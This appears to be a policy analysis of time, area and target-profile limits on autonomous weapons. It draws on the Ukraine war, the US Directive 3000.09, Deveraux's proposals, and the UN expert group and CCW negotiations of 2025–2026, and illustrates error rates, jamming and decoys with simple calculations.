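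Some targets in the sea off Ukraine have been civilian-type vessels. *From steppe to sea, a Ukrainian drone unit hunts Russian ships* (Karazy and Peleschuk, 2026) reports that Ukrainian drones hit more than 180 vessels and other targets at sea within a few weeks in the summer of 2026. *Ukraine Says Drones Hit 10 Russian Shadow Fleet Tankers* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that they struck eight sanctioned fuel tankers, a ferry and a cargo ship on one night in July. A sanctioned tanker has the same shape as any other tanker, so a weapon searching by shape could not tell them apart.

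Suppose the weapon searches 100 square kilometres in each setting. In the front-line strip, that area holds 15 enemy vehicles, three of them tanks, along with five civilian vehicles, 300 enemy soldiers who are still fighting, and 50 people whom the law protects, including civilians, medics and wounded soldiers. In the strait, it holds one enemy warship and 100 civilian vessels, the density used earlier. A narrow profile matches 90% of the right targets and one in a thousand of the civilian objects, while a broad profile matches everything of the same general kind as the target.

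| Where and what the weapon searches for | Wrong matches | Enemy matches | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-line strip, tanks | 0.005 | 2.7 | 0.2% |
| Same, with one friendly tank of the same type nearby | 0.905 | 2.7 | 25% |
| Front-line strip, any vehicle | 5 | 15 | 25% |
| Front-line strip, any person | 50 | 300 | 14% |
| Busy strait, one class of warship | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Busy strait, any ship | 100 | 1 | 99% |

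The challenge therefore succeeds for tanks. With a narrow target profile and no friendly tanks in the area, the weapon does far better in the strip than in the strait. It loses this advantage once a friendly tank of the same type enters the strip. This is a realistic risk in Ukraine, because both armies use Soviet-designed tanks and troop carriers and have put captured vehicles back into service. Rival navies are much less likely to sail the same class of ship.

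The row for people shows why a strip with few civilians still has protected people in it: the fighting brings medics and leaves soldiers wounded. Many Ukrainian medics have stopped marking their vehicles because they believe the red cross attracts Russian fire, so an exception for marked ambulances would not cover those vehicles. The same tracked ground robot may also take ammunition to a trench in the morning and bring a wounded soldier back in the afternoon, with little change in its outline from above.

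Some civilians also remain. The Insider has described residents leaving part of the Dnipropetrovsk region during a Russian advance, with drones flying "right above the stores". People often stay because they are old, poor or caring for someone, and those who leave drive out on roads that soldiers also use. The strip also moves with the front, so a village that had open shops last month may be inside it today. A commander who relies on a map of evacuated areas therefore needs a recent one.

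UN human rights monitors attribute at least 395 civilian deaths and 2,635 injuries to short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025. Pilots flew most of these drones and could see their targets on video. In the city of Kherson, UN investigators found that Russian units had attacked civilians deliberately. Having a person choose the target therefore does not protect civilians if that person intends to kill them. The casualties also confirm that civilians are still within reach of drones near the front.

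Armies also have reasons to use autonomy well beyond the strip. *Ukraine’s New Drones Turn Russian Supply Routes Into Hunting Grounds* (Orlova, 2026) describes drones that attack military supplies up to 300 kilometres behind the front. Autonomy is especially attractive at that range because jamming and distance make it hard for a pilot to stay in contact with the drone. But the lorries that carry supplies share the roads with ordinary traffic. A search for lorries 200 kilometres from the front is much closer to the "any vehicle" row than to the "tanks" row, and would probably cover far more civilian vehicles than the five in the example.

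### When a weapon does not know where it is

Limiting a weapon to the front-line strip works only if the weapon can determine its position correctly. Most drones calculate their position from the timing of satellite signals, which are very weak by the time they reach the ground. Jamming blocks these signals with noise, leaving the receiver unable to give a position, while spoofing replaces them with false signals that make it give a wrong one.

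A jammed weapon can detect that it has no position fix, treat the area condition in its minimum engagement criteria as unmet and hold fire, but a spoofed weapon may treat the condition as met while it is flying over a village outside the area. The software can work as written and still allow a wrong strike, as with the Patriot in 2003.

Without satellites, a weapon can estimate its position from its speed and heading. The error grows with time: a drone that misjudges the wind by 5 metres a second drifts 3 kilometres in ten minutes. To be sure of staying inside a square area with sides of length *L*, a weapon whose position may be wrong by up to *m* has to keep that far from every edge. The area it can use is then

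$$A_{\text{usable}} = (L - 2m)^2$$

If a search area of 10 by 10 kilometres is reduced on every side by the weapon's maximum position error, it shrinks from 100 square kilometres to 64 for an error of 1 kilometre, to 16 for 3 kilometres, and to nothing for 5 kilometres. A user who leaves out this margin has a larger nominal search area but no longer knows where the weapon may strike.

A drone can get round this by comparing what its camera sees with stored pictures of the ground, like those in the Molniya. Satellite jamming does not affect the comparison, but cloud, darkness, snow and heavy shelling that has changed the landscape can. Engineers can also make the weapon abort when two sources of position disagree. Near the front, this check might abort most flights, and commanders would be tempted to turn it off.

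Jamming also weakens area limits and human supervision at the same time. An area limit relies on a satellite signal and a supervisor relies on a radio link, and the same stretch of front may lose both. Time limits and a single warhead hold up much better, because an onboard clock and a small battery need no outside signal.

Drones that cross into neighbouring countries show how a boundary can fail, though the cause is often disputed. In August 2025 a drone crashed in a field in Estonia, and the Estonian authorities thought it was probably a Ukrainian drone that Russian jamming had thrown off course. On the night of 9 September, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Belarus blamed jamming and Russia said it had planned no strikes in Poland, but the Polish government considered the incursion deliberate. Navigation error is a less likely explanation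 for so many drones in one night, but it is possible if they all flew through the same interference.

The risk of drones straying into Poland has continued into 2026. In mid-September, Polish airports suspended operations for a third day in a row during Russian attacks on Ukraine, according to УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026). Airports may close as a precaution, so the closures do not show that a drone crossed the border. Long-range drones like those of 2025 normally fly to programmed coordinates and do not search for targets. A drone that searches for targets might, if it strayed in the same way, find something in Poland that matched its target profile.

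### Decoys, and rules the enemy has read

A decoy works by meeting the target profile. If a weapon cannot tell real rocket launchers from copies and strikes the first match it finds, its chance of hitting a real one is

$$\frac{R}{R + D}$$

where *R* is the number of real launchers and *D* the number of decoys. With three decoys for each launcher, the chance is one in four, and the attacker needs about four times as many munitions. Ukraine built wooden copies of American HIMARS rocket launchers in 2022, and Ukrainian officials said that they drew at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Russian soldiers had chosen those targets, so decoys fool people as well. A person, however, may become suspicious after the third launcher that burns like timber, whereas a fixed profile will match the fourth just as readily.

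Decoys are also used in the air. Russia sends cheap, unarmed drones along with its attack drones, and Ukrainian air defences have to treat both as threats. Some of the drones that entered Poland were decoys of this type. An air decoy mostly uses up one of the defender's interceptors, but a decoy on land can also change where a weapon explodes. A weapon that is working correctly will strike a farm if there is a fake howitzer beside the farmhouse.

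An enemy who can learn the rule from a captured weapon doesn't have to guess which decoys to build. Several of the drones sent against Zaporizhzhia failed to explode and stayed largely intact, and the computer from the July attack was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could read which targets it was programmed to find. A city that knows a weapon searches for propane tanks can cover the tanks or put up empty ones in a field. Weapons that sink or destroy themselves reveal less, but an army that launches cheap drones in waves has to expect the enemy to recover some duds.

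The attacker can respond by encrypting the computer or changing the profile. Changing the profile is getting easier. *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine* (Poda, 2026), citing a report by the AI company Anthropic, describes Russian operators who hand much of their weapons work to AI agents. But each new profile has an unknown rate of false matches, and a rule left unchanged long enough for proper testing also gives the enemy time to learn it. A naval gun largely avoids this problem because a missile must fly towards the ship to hit it.

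### What nobody has counted

Field reports cannot provide *q*, the chance that a non-target meets the criteria, because nobody outside the armed forces knows how often these weapons have flown. Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. One fatal strike on civilians would be 2% of flights if there were 50 before August, or 0.1% if there were 1,000. Both flight counts are guesses, and there may have been more strikes than the one investigators could document.

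An exploding drone destroys much of the evidence about how it chose its target, so the best-preserved computers come from drones that failed. Ukrainian investigators can collect wreckage in Zaporizhzhia, but independent investigators can hardly do so in occupied Crimea. Meduza notes that there are no reports of deaths from Ukraine's tests in Crimea. That may mean the tests harmed nobody, or that nobody could trace a death to them. Wrong strikes on soldiers are even less likely to become known. If a drone kills someone who was trying to surrender in an empty field, the only record may be a video that the drone's own side does not want to publish, and a drone without a communications link may not send one.

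Most of the people who do know have a commercial or political interest in the subject. Fedorov, who disclosed the Crimean tests, lost the post of defence minister in July 2026. Two months later he announced the "Army of Robots", a venture that combines investment, production and research (Farrell, 2026, *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative*). In Prensa Libre's *Exministro de Defensa de Ucrania afirma que los robots con IA son* (2026), he argues that Ukraine should get ahead in autonomous weapons before regulating them. LB.ua's interview is with the communications director of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes guidance systems for drones. Ukrainian officials who display Nvidia chips from Russian wreckage also want tighter export controls. These sources have more reason to publicise hits, or the enemy's crimes, than their own side's mistakes. Their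 accounts may still be true, and a former minister or a drone maker may be the only person able to describe a weapon at all.

Wood and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy means anyone writing about such systems must make some educated guesses, and observe that journalists often seem to repeat the marketing of one large supplier, Palantir. Armies could replace much of this guesswork by logging the limits set for every autonomous flight, the object struck and what it turned out to be. They would also need to log the same details for piloted drones. Without these logs, a commander can learn from the reports that a drone can find a tank by itself, but not whether it strikes the wrong thing more or less often than the pilot it replaces.

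## What armed forces and governments require, and what they dispute

Outsiders cannot see the limits Russia and Ukraine set for their drones. The United States publishes its general policy, Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2017 and 2023. It gives no figures for time or area. Commanders choose those for each mission and seldom make them public.

### The American directive

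The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive set only a time limit, requiring an autonomous weapon to complete its engagements within a period that matched its commander's intentions. The 2023 version adds a geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". A weapon that cannot stay within these limits must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before it continues. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, concludes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

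Suppose a commander gives a loitering munition one hour to search a square of 10 by 10 kilometres. If it finds nothing in that time, it may not extend its own search. It can request more time over a working link, but it must stop if the enemy has jammed the link. Deveraux describes a stricter rule, under which a weapon that cannot get guidance must destroy itself or return to base. The published clause requires only that the weapon end the engagement, so designers can choose how.

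A limit of twelve hours over a whole province would also satisfy the clause, provided the commander intended it and tests gave "sufficient confidence" that the weapon would comply. In the 2012 version, tests were to "ensure" this. Scharre calls the 2023 wording softer. It is also more accurate, because no number of trials can rule out a failure. The 2023 version makes the Pentagon's research chief responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability but does not specify them.

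The directive does not apply to mines. A mine that waits for months is therefore exempt from the time limit, although mines have the worst record of any weapon that strikes without supervision.

Most new autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before development and again before they enter service. The main exemption is for supervised weapons that defend a base, ship or vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, and that select only "materiel" targets, meaning objects and not people. A weapon that selects people is not forbidden, but it has to go through the senior review.

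The 2023 revision also loosened the exemption. Previously, a supervised weapon had to be in the same place as the people it defended, who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Now the weapon can be elsewhere on a network, and it can guard an uncrewed vehicle without senior review. The older air defences had a good record partly because their users were on the spot.

Another addition requires the Pentagon to review a modified weapon again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures differ substantially from those covered by the original approval. This should trigger a new review of a target recogniser that engineers tested in a desert and then adapted for a jungle. A move from open country to a nearby town in the same campaign is less certain to trigger one, because someone must first decide that the difference is substantial.

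### Deveraux's checklist

In a US Army War College monograph of January 2026, Deveraux treats the 2023 version as current policy and finds it too vague about how weapons should be used. The document is short but uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times, and most of its detail concerns how to develop and approve a weapon. Deveraux wants the Pentagon to state what commanders must do before they launch a weapon.

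According to Deveraux, early restrictions will probably affect the US Army most, because land warfare is the most likely to put these weapons in morally ambiguous situations. The restrictions Deveraux suggests concern targets and places, even though this reasoning is close to the common view that the domain of warfare is what matters. The Pentagon could forbid attacks on people and on wheeled military vehicles that resemble civilian ones, and restrict the weapons over dense cities or where a mistake might have strategic consequences. These rules would still allow a munition to search for tanks in an empty valley.

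A stricter policy would permit only targets that are easy to distinguish, such as air defences and tracked vehicles. Deveraux accepts that this would address the most pressing international concerns but thinks it would make the weapons much less useful. Deveraux therefore favours a few outright prohibitions and a checklist for everything else. Staffs would set the flight path, the engagement area and how long the weapon may operate without human contact. They would adjust the permitted targets to the weapon and the phase of the operation, as artillery staffs already do. They would also record why the mission needs an autonomous weapon, for example because of jamming or a lack of air support.

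A river crossing shows the advantage of letting a brigade set its own limits. Before the crossing, the brigade might let its munitions attack any tracked vehicle on the far bank for 40 minutes. Once its own tanks are across, the staff would remove tracked vehicles from the target list and leave only enemy radars. If Washington had set a permanent list, the staff could not make that change, and the munitions could kill the brigade's own crews.

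The same freedom lets a staff loosen the limits under pressure. In one of Deveraux's scenarios, a swarm of small drones protects a unit from enemy aircraft and drones, and the commander may stop supervising it if the enemy is about to overrun the position. Deveraux also argues that a desperate situation requires less certainty about targets than a planned strike. An emergency may change how much risk a commander can justify, but it does not improve the weapon's ability to distinguish friendly drones from enemy ones.

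Deveraux's main safeguard against loose limits is to vary the level of command that may approve a launch. A division or joint task force would have to approve the most controversial weapons, which operate deep in enemy territory, while a brigade or even a battalion could approve others. Deveraux warns that reserving every decision for the highest levels would turn a tactical tool into a strategic weapon that few units could use.

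Deveraux also wants units to report unintended engagements and suggests a central database like the one the Pentagon keeps for aviation accidents. This could provide some of the records missing from Ukraine. However, in Deveraux's example of an attack deep behind enemy lines, many strikes would probably go unobserved, so the database would be least complete for the weapons that people supervise least.

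### How much human control is enough

In 2021, Robert Work proposed a test for deciding whether people have exercised enough judgment over an autonomous weapon. As Deveraux reports it, the decision to use the weapon must be one step in a process that follows directly from a person's deliberate choice to make a lawful attack. Work thought that direct control over every part of an engagement would be impractical and overburden operators in combat.

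A commander who orders an attack on a tank battalion passes this test by launching munitions into the valley where the battalion is deployed, but might also pass by launching them into a whole province for a day, because the test sets no maximum time or area. The test therefore needs, at a minimum, something like the directive's clause on time and geography.

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini argue that the necessary degree of human control varies with the weapon's task and surroundings, but that it should be high by default, with a person choosing or approving each target. Governments could agree on exceptions, such as defences against incoming projectiles, where a person may only have time to veto an attack.

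The two approaches could reach the same result for a ship's missile defence. They differ over new cases, such as a munition that searches for rocket launchers in a thinly populated region. Work's test would let a commander use it as part of a deliberate, lawful attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require closer human control until governments had agreed on an exception. Reaching agreement would be slow, but this requirement would put the burden of proof on those who want less control.

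### The UN expert group's text

The UN group's draft of December 2025, the CCW GGE on LAWS rolling text, contained the fullest list of limits that governments had provisionally accepted. Its most general rule would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It then recommended more specific measures, under which states should:

- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
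- confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects";
- make sure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention;
- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself.

The rule on mission parameters prevents a weapon from changing its other limits. For example, a munition that learns during flight that its targets tend to hide beyond the boundary must not move the boundary. The draft specifically mentions real-time machine learning.

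In August 2026, the ICRC noted that the chair's July draft no longer contained the restriction to "military objects", which the ICRC understood to mean objects that are military by nature. It still endorsed the draft as a basis for negotiating a treaty, but asked for the restriction to be restored and for a ban on weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. The first part of that ban repeats the Ottawa Convention's definition of an anti-personnel mine.

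The ICRC gives two other reasons for the ban besides the legal difficulty of recognising civilians and soldiers who are out of the fight. Police and security forces might adopt the weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only when it is absolutely necessary. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire or modify these weapons, as they have done with others.

In the earlier example of a front-line strip in Ukraine, the ICRC's additions would rule out a search for any person, where 14% of matches were wrong, or for any vehicle, where 25% were wrong. They would still allow a search for tanks, where 0.2% were wrong.

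The group also argued over wording. Reaching Critical Will, which follows the talks for disarmament campaigners, reported in January that some participants wanted to restore earlier language on predictability, reliability and traceability. The July draft included that language. The chair amended it again in September because some delegations did not accept the three words as agreed legal terms, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

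The chair deleted another paragraph, which Austria described as dealing with manufacturing and other issues. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. The limits on target, time and area probably fared better. The chair described part of the paragraph on human control as essentially in line with the group's 2023 report, which had called for such limits.

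According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained before the group adopted its report that the group's definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A sentry gun with an autonomous mode would therefore count even if every customer kept that mode switched off. The chair also distinguished between a category of targets from which the weapon chooses and a specific group that people have identified, such as a particular formation. On this reading, a shell that can only attack vehicles in a battery its gunners have already located may fall outside the definition, while a munition that searches a district for any tank falls within it.

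Before joining the consensus, Türkiye put on record its understanding that the text allows a weapon to act autonomously within mission parameters that a person has authorised, and does not require constant direct control. An army that reads the text this way could treat well-chosen pre-set limits as sufficient human control.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the agreement a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that the group had deleted important paragraphs (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, transcript). Austria still considered the result a solid basis for negotiations.

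The rules and proposals differ most over who sets the limits.

| | Permitted targets | Time and area | People as targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2023 | No general list | Must match the commander's intentions | Possible after senior review |
| Deveraux's proposal | A few prohibitions; otherwise set for each mission | Set for each mission by checklist | Could be forbidden |
| UN draft, December 2025 | "Military objects" | States should limit both | No specific ban |
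| ICRC's proposal | Objects that are military by nature | Keep the July draft's measures on human control | Banned |

None of these has a separate rule for land, sea or air.

### The November 2026 conference

The parties to the convention met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the group's text. Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to begin treaty negotiations. They planned 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end.

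The conference agreed to neither. It gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an international instrument and put off deciding whether it would be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Jurist attributes this outcome to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal.

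The main positions in September and November were as follows.

| Government or organisation | Position |
|---|---|
| The seven states | Negotiate a binding protocol |
| United States | Voluntary, non-binding norms instead of immediate treaty prohibitions |
| Russia | Existing law is enough; human control matters, but each state should choose its form |
| Türkiye | The group's work should not lead to a binding instrument |
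| China | Continue developing rules under a mandate that all can accept |
| United Kingdom | Continue within the convention under a mandate with broad support |
| ICRC | Binding rules, with negotiations to start at once |

The level of support for a treaty depends on what counts as support. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts 98 states in favor, while Jurist describes the same 98 as supporting or being open to negotiating one. Earlier, in late October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, but such a vote commits a government to much less than a treaty would. Under the consensus rule, an objection can block a treaty however many states support it.

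The Swiss president of the conference called the result a significant step forward, but the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, acknowledged in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that people could view the result optimistically or pessimistically. Governments now have an agreed text to work from, but until at least 2028 its limits will probably bind only the armed forces that choose to adopt them.

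### Whether fixed limits can be tested, audited and taught

A fixed limit is easier to test than a judgment. Engineers can fly a munition towards its boundary many times, with and without jamming, and count how often it turns back. No similar test exists for whether software has correctly weighed civilian harm against military advantage, because people disagree about the right answer. But a successful boundary test shows only that the weapon stays within its limit. Deciding whether a one-hour limit is short enough for a particular town requires evidence about that town.

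Limits also help investigators. If a commander allowed 30 minutes and the munition struck after 41, something was wrong with the weapon. If it hit a bus after 20 minutes, inside its area, it may have worked as its users specified, and investigators have to look at whoever approved the target profile. If a weapon judges each case itself, investigators have no such limits to compare its behavior against. The US directive calls for technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain, but Deveraux doubts that machine learning will always allow this and suggests relying more on audits after the event.

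Staffs can learn a list of limits in a classroom and practise applying it. Deveraux proposes a formal qualification, with written requirements and simulated missions, like the one for soldiers who direct artillery and air strikes. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, has prepared a field manual with scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Such exercises could teach officers to recognise when a limit no longer fits the situation. But training can also teach people to trust a system too readily, as it did with the Patriot crews of 2003.

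### What fixed limits cost

Opponents object that any rule stricter than the law must forbid some lawful attacks. If an enemy rocket launcher moves 200 metres beyond the boundary, the munition may not attack it, even if no civilians are nearby. Russia says it sees no convincing case for extra restrictions and expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm in war. If these weapons do hit the wrong target less often than others, a strict limit could lead to more civilian deaths by making an army use artillery instead.

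Supporters of limits can answer that armies already forgo some lawful targets. Gunners do not fire across a boundary into another unit's area without permission, even though some targets there are lawful. A limit also provides a margin for error when nobody can check each strike. The objection about artillery is harder to answer because it depends on comparative error rates that armies have not published. It is strongest where the alternative is an unguided barrage and weakest where a person could watch the target through a drone's camera.

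Limits can also become outdated. A treaty may take ten years to negotiate and longer to amend, while drone makers in Ukraine change their products within weeks. A rule that named particular vehicles or sensors would soon be useless. The ICRC's restriction should last longer because it refers to a legal category, which covers a new type of tank as soon as an army builds one. A ground robot that carries both ammunition and wounded soldiers would be harder to classify. Checklists can be revised much faster, but the people who revise them may also want the next attack to succeed.

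Units without communications bear the highest cost. Suppose a rule lets a munition search only until there is a 2% chance that its user's assessment is out of date, and suppose it finds a suitable target on average once per hour of searching. The chance of finding one within *t* hours is

$$P_{\text{find}} = 1 - e^{-t}$$

The rule has very different effects at the two rates of change given earlier: one change every hundred hours in the quiet setting and one every two hours in the contested town.

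| | Quiet setting | Contested town |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted search | 2 hours | 2.4 minutes |
| Chance of finding a target | 87% | 4% |
| Munitions needed for an 87% chance | 1 | 50 |

The same rule applies in both places, but an army in the town needs 50 times as many munitions for the same chance of success. This supports Deveraux's prediction that restrictions will burden the Army most, although the cause is how quickly conditions change, not the land itself. A navy in a crowded strait would have the same problem if conditions there changed as quickly.

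A working link removes much of the burden. If an operator can check the scene every 2.4 minutes, one munition can keep searching for two hours while the risk of an outdated assessment stays at or below 2%. A unit whose link is jammed can't do this, so its commander will have a strong argument for an exception. With an exception that let a single munition search the town for two hours, the unit would use 49 fewer munitions, but the chance that the assessment is out of date by the end would rise from 2% to 63%.
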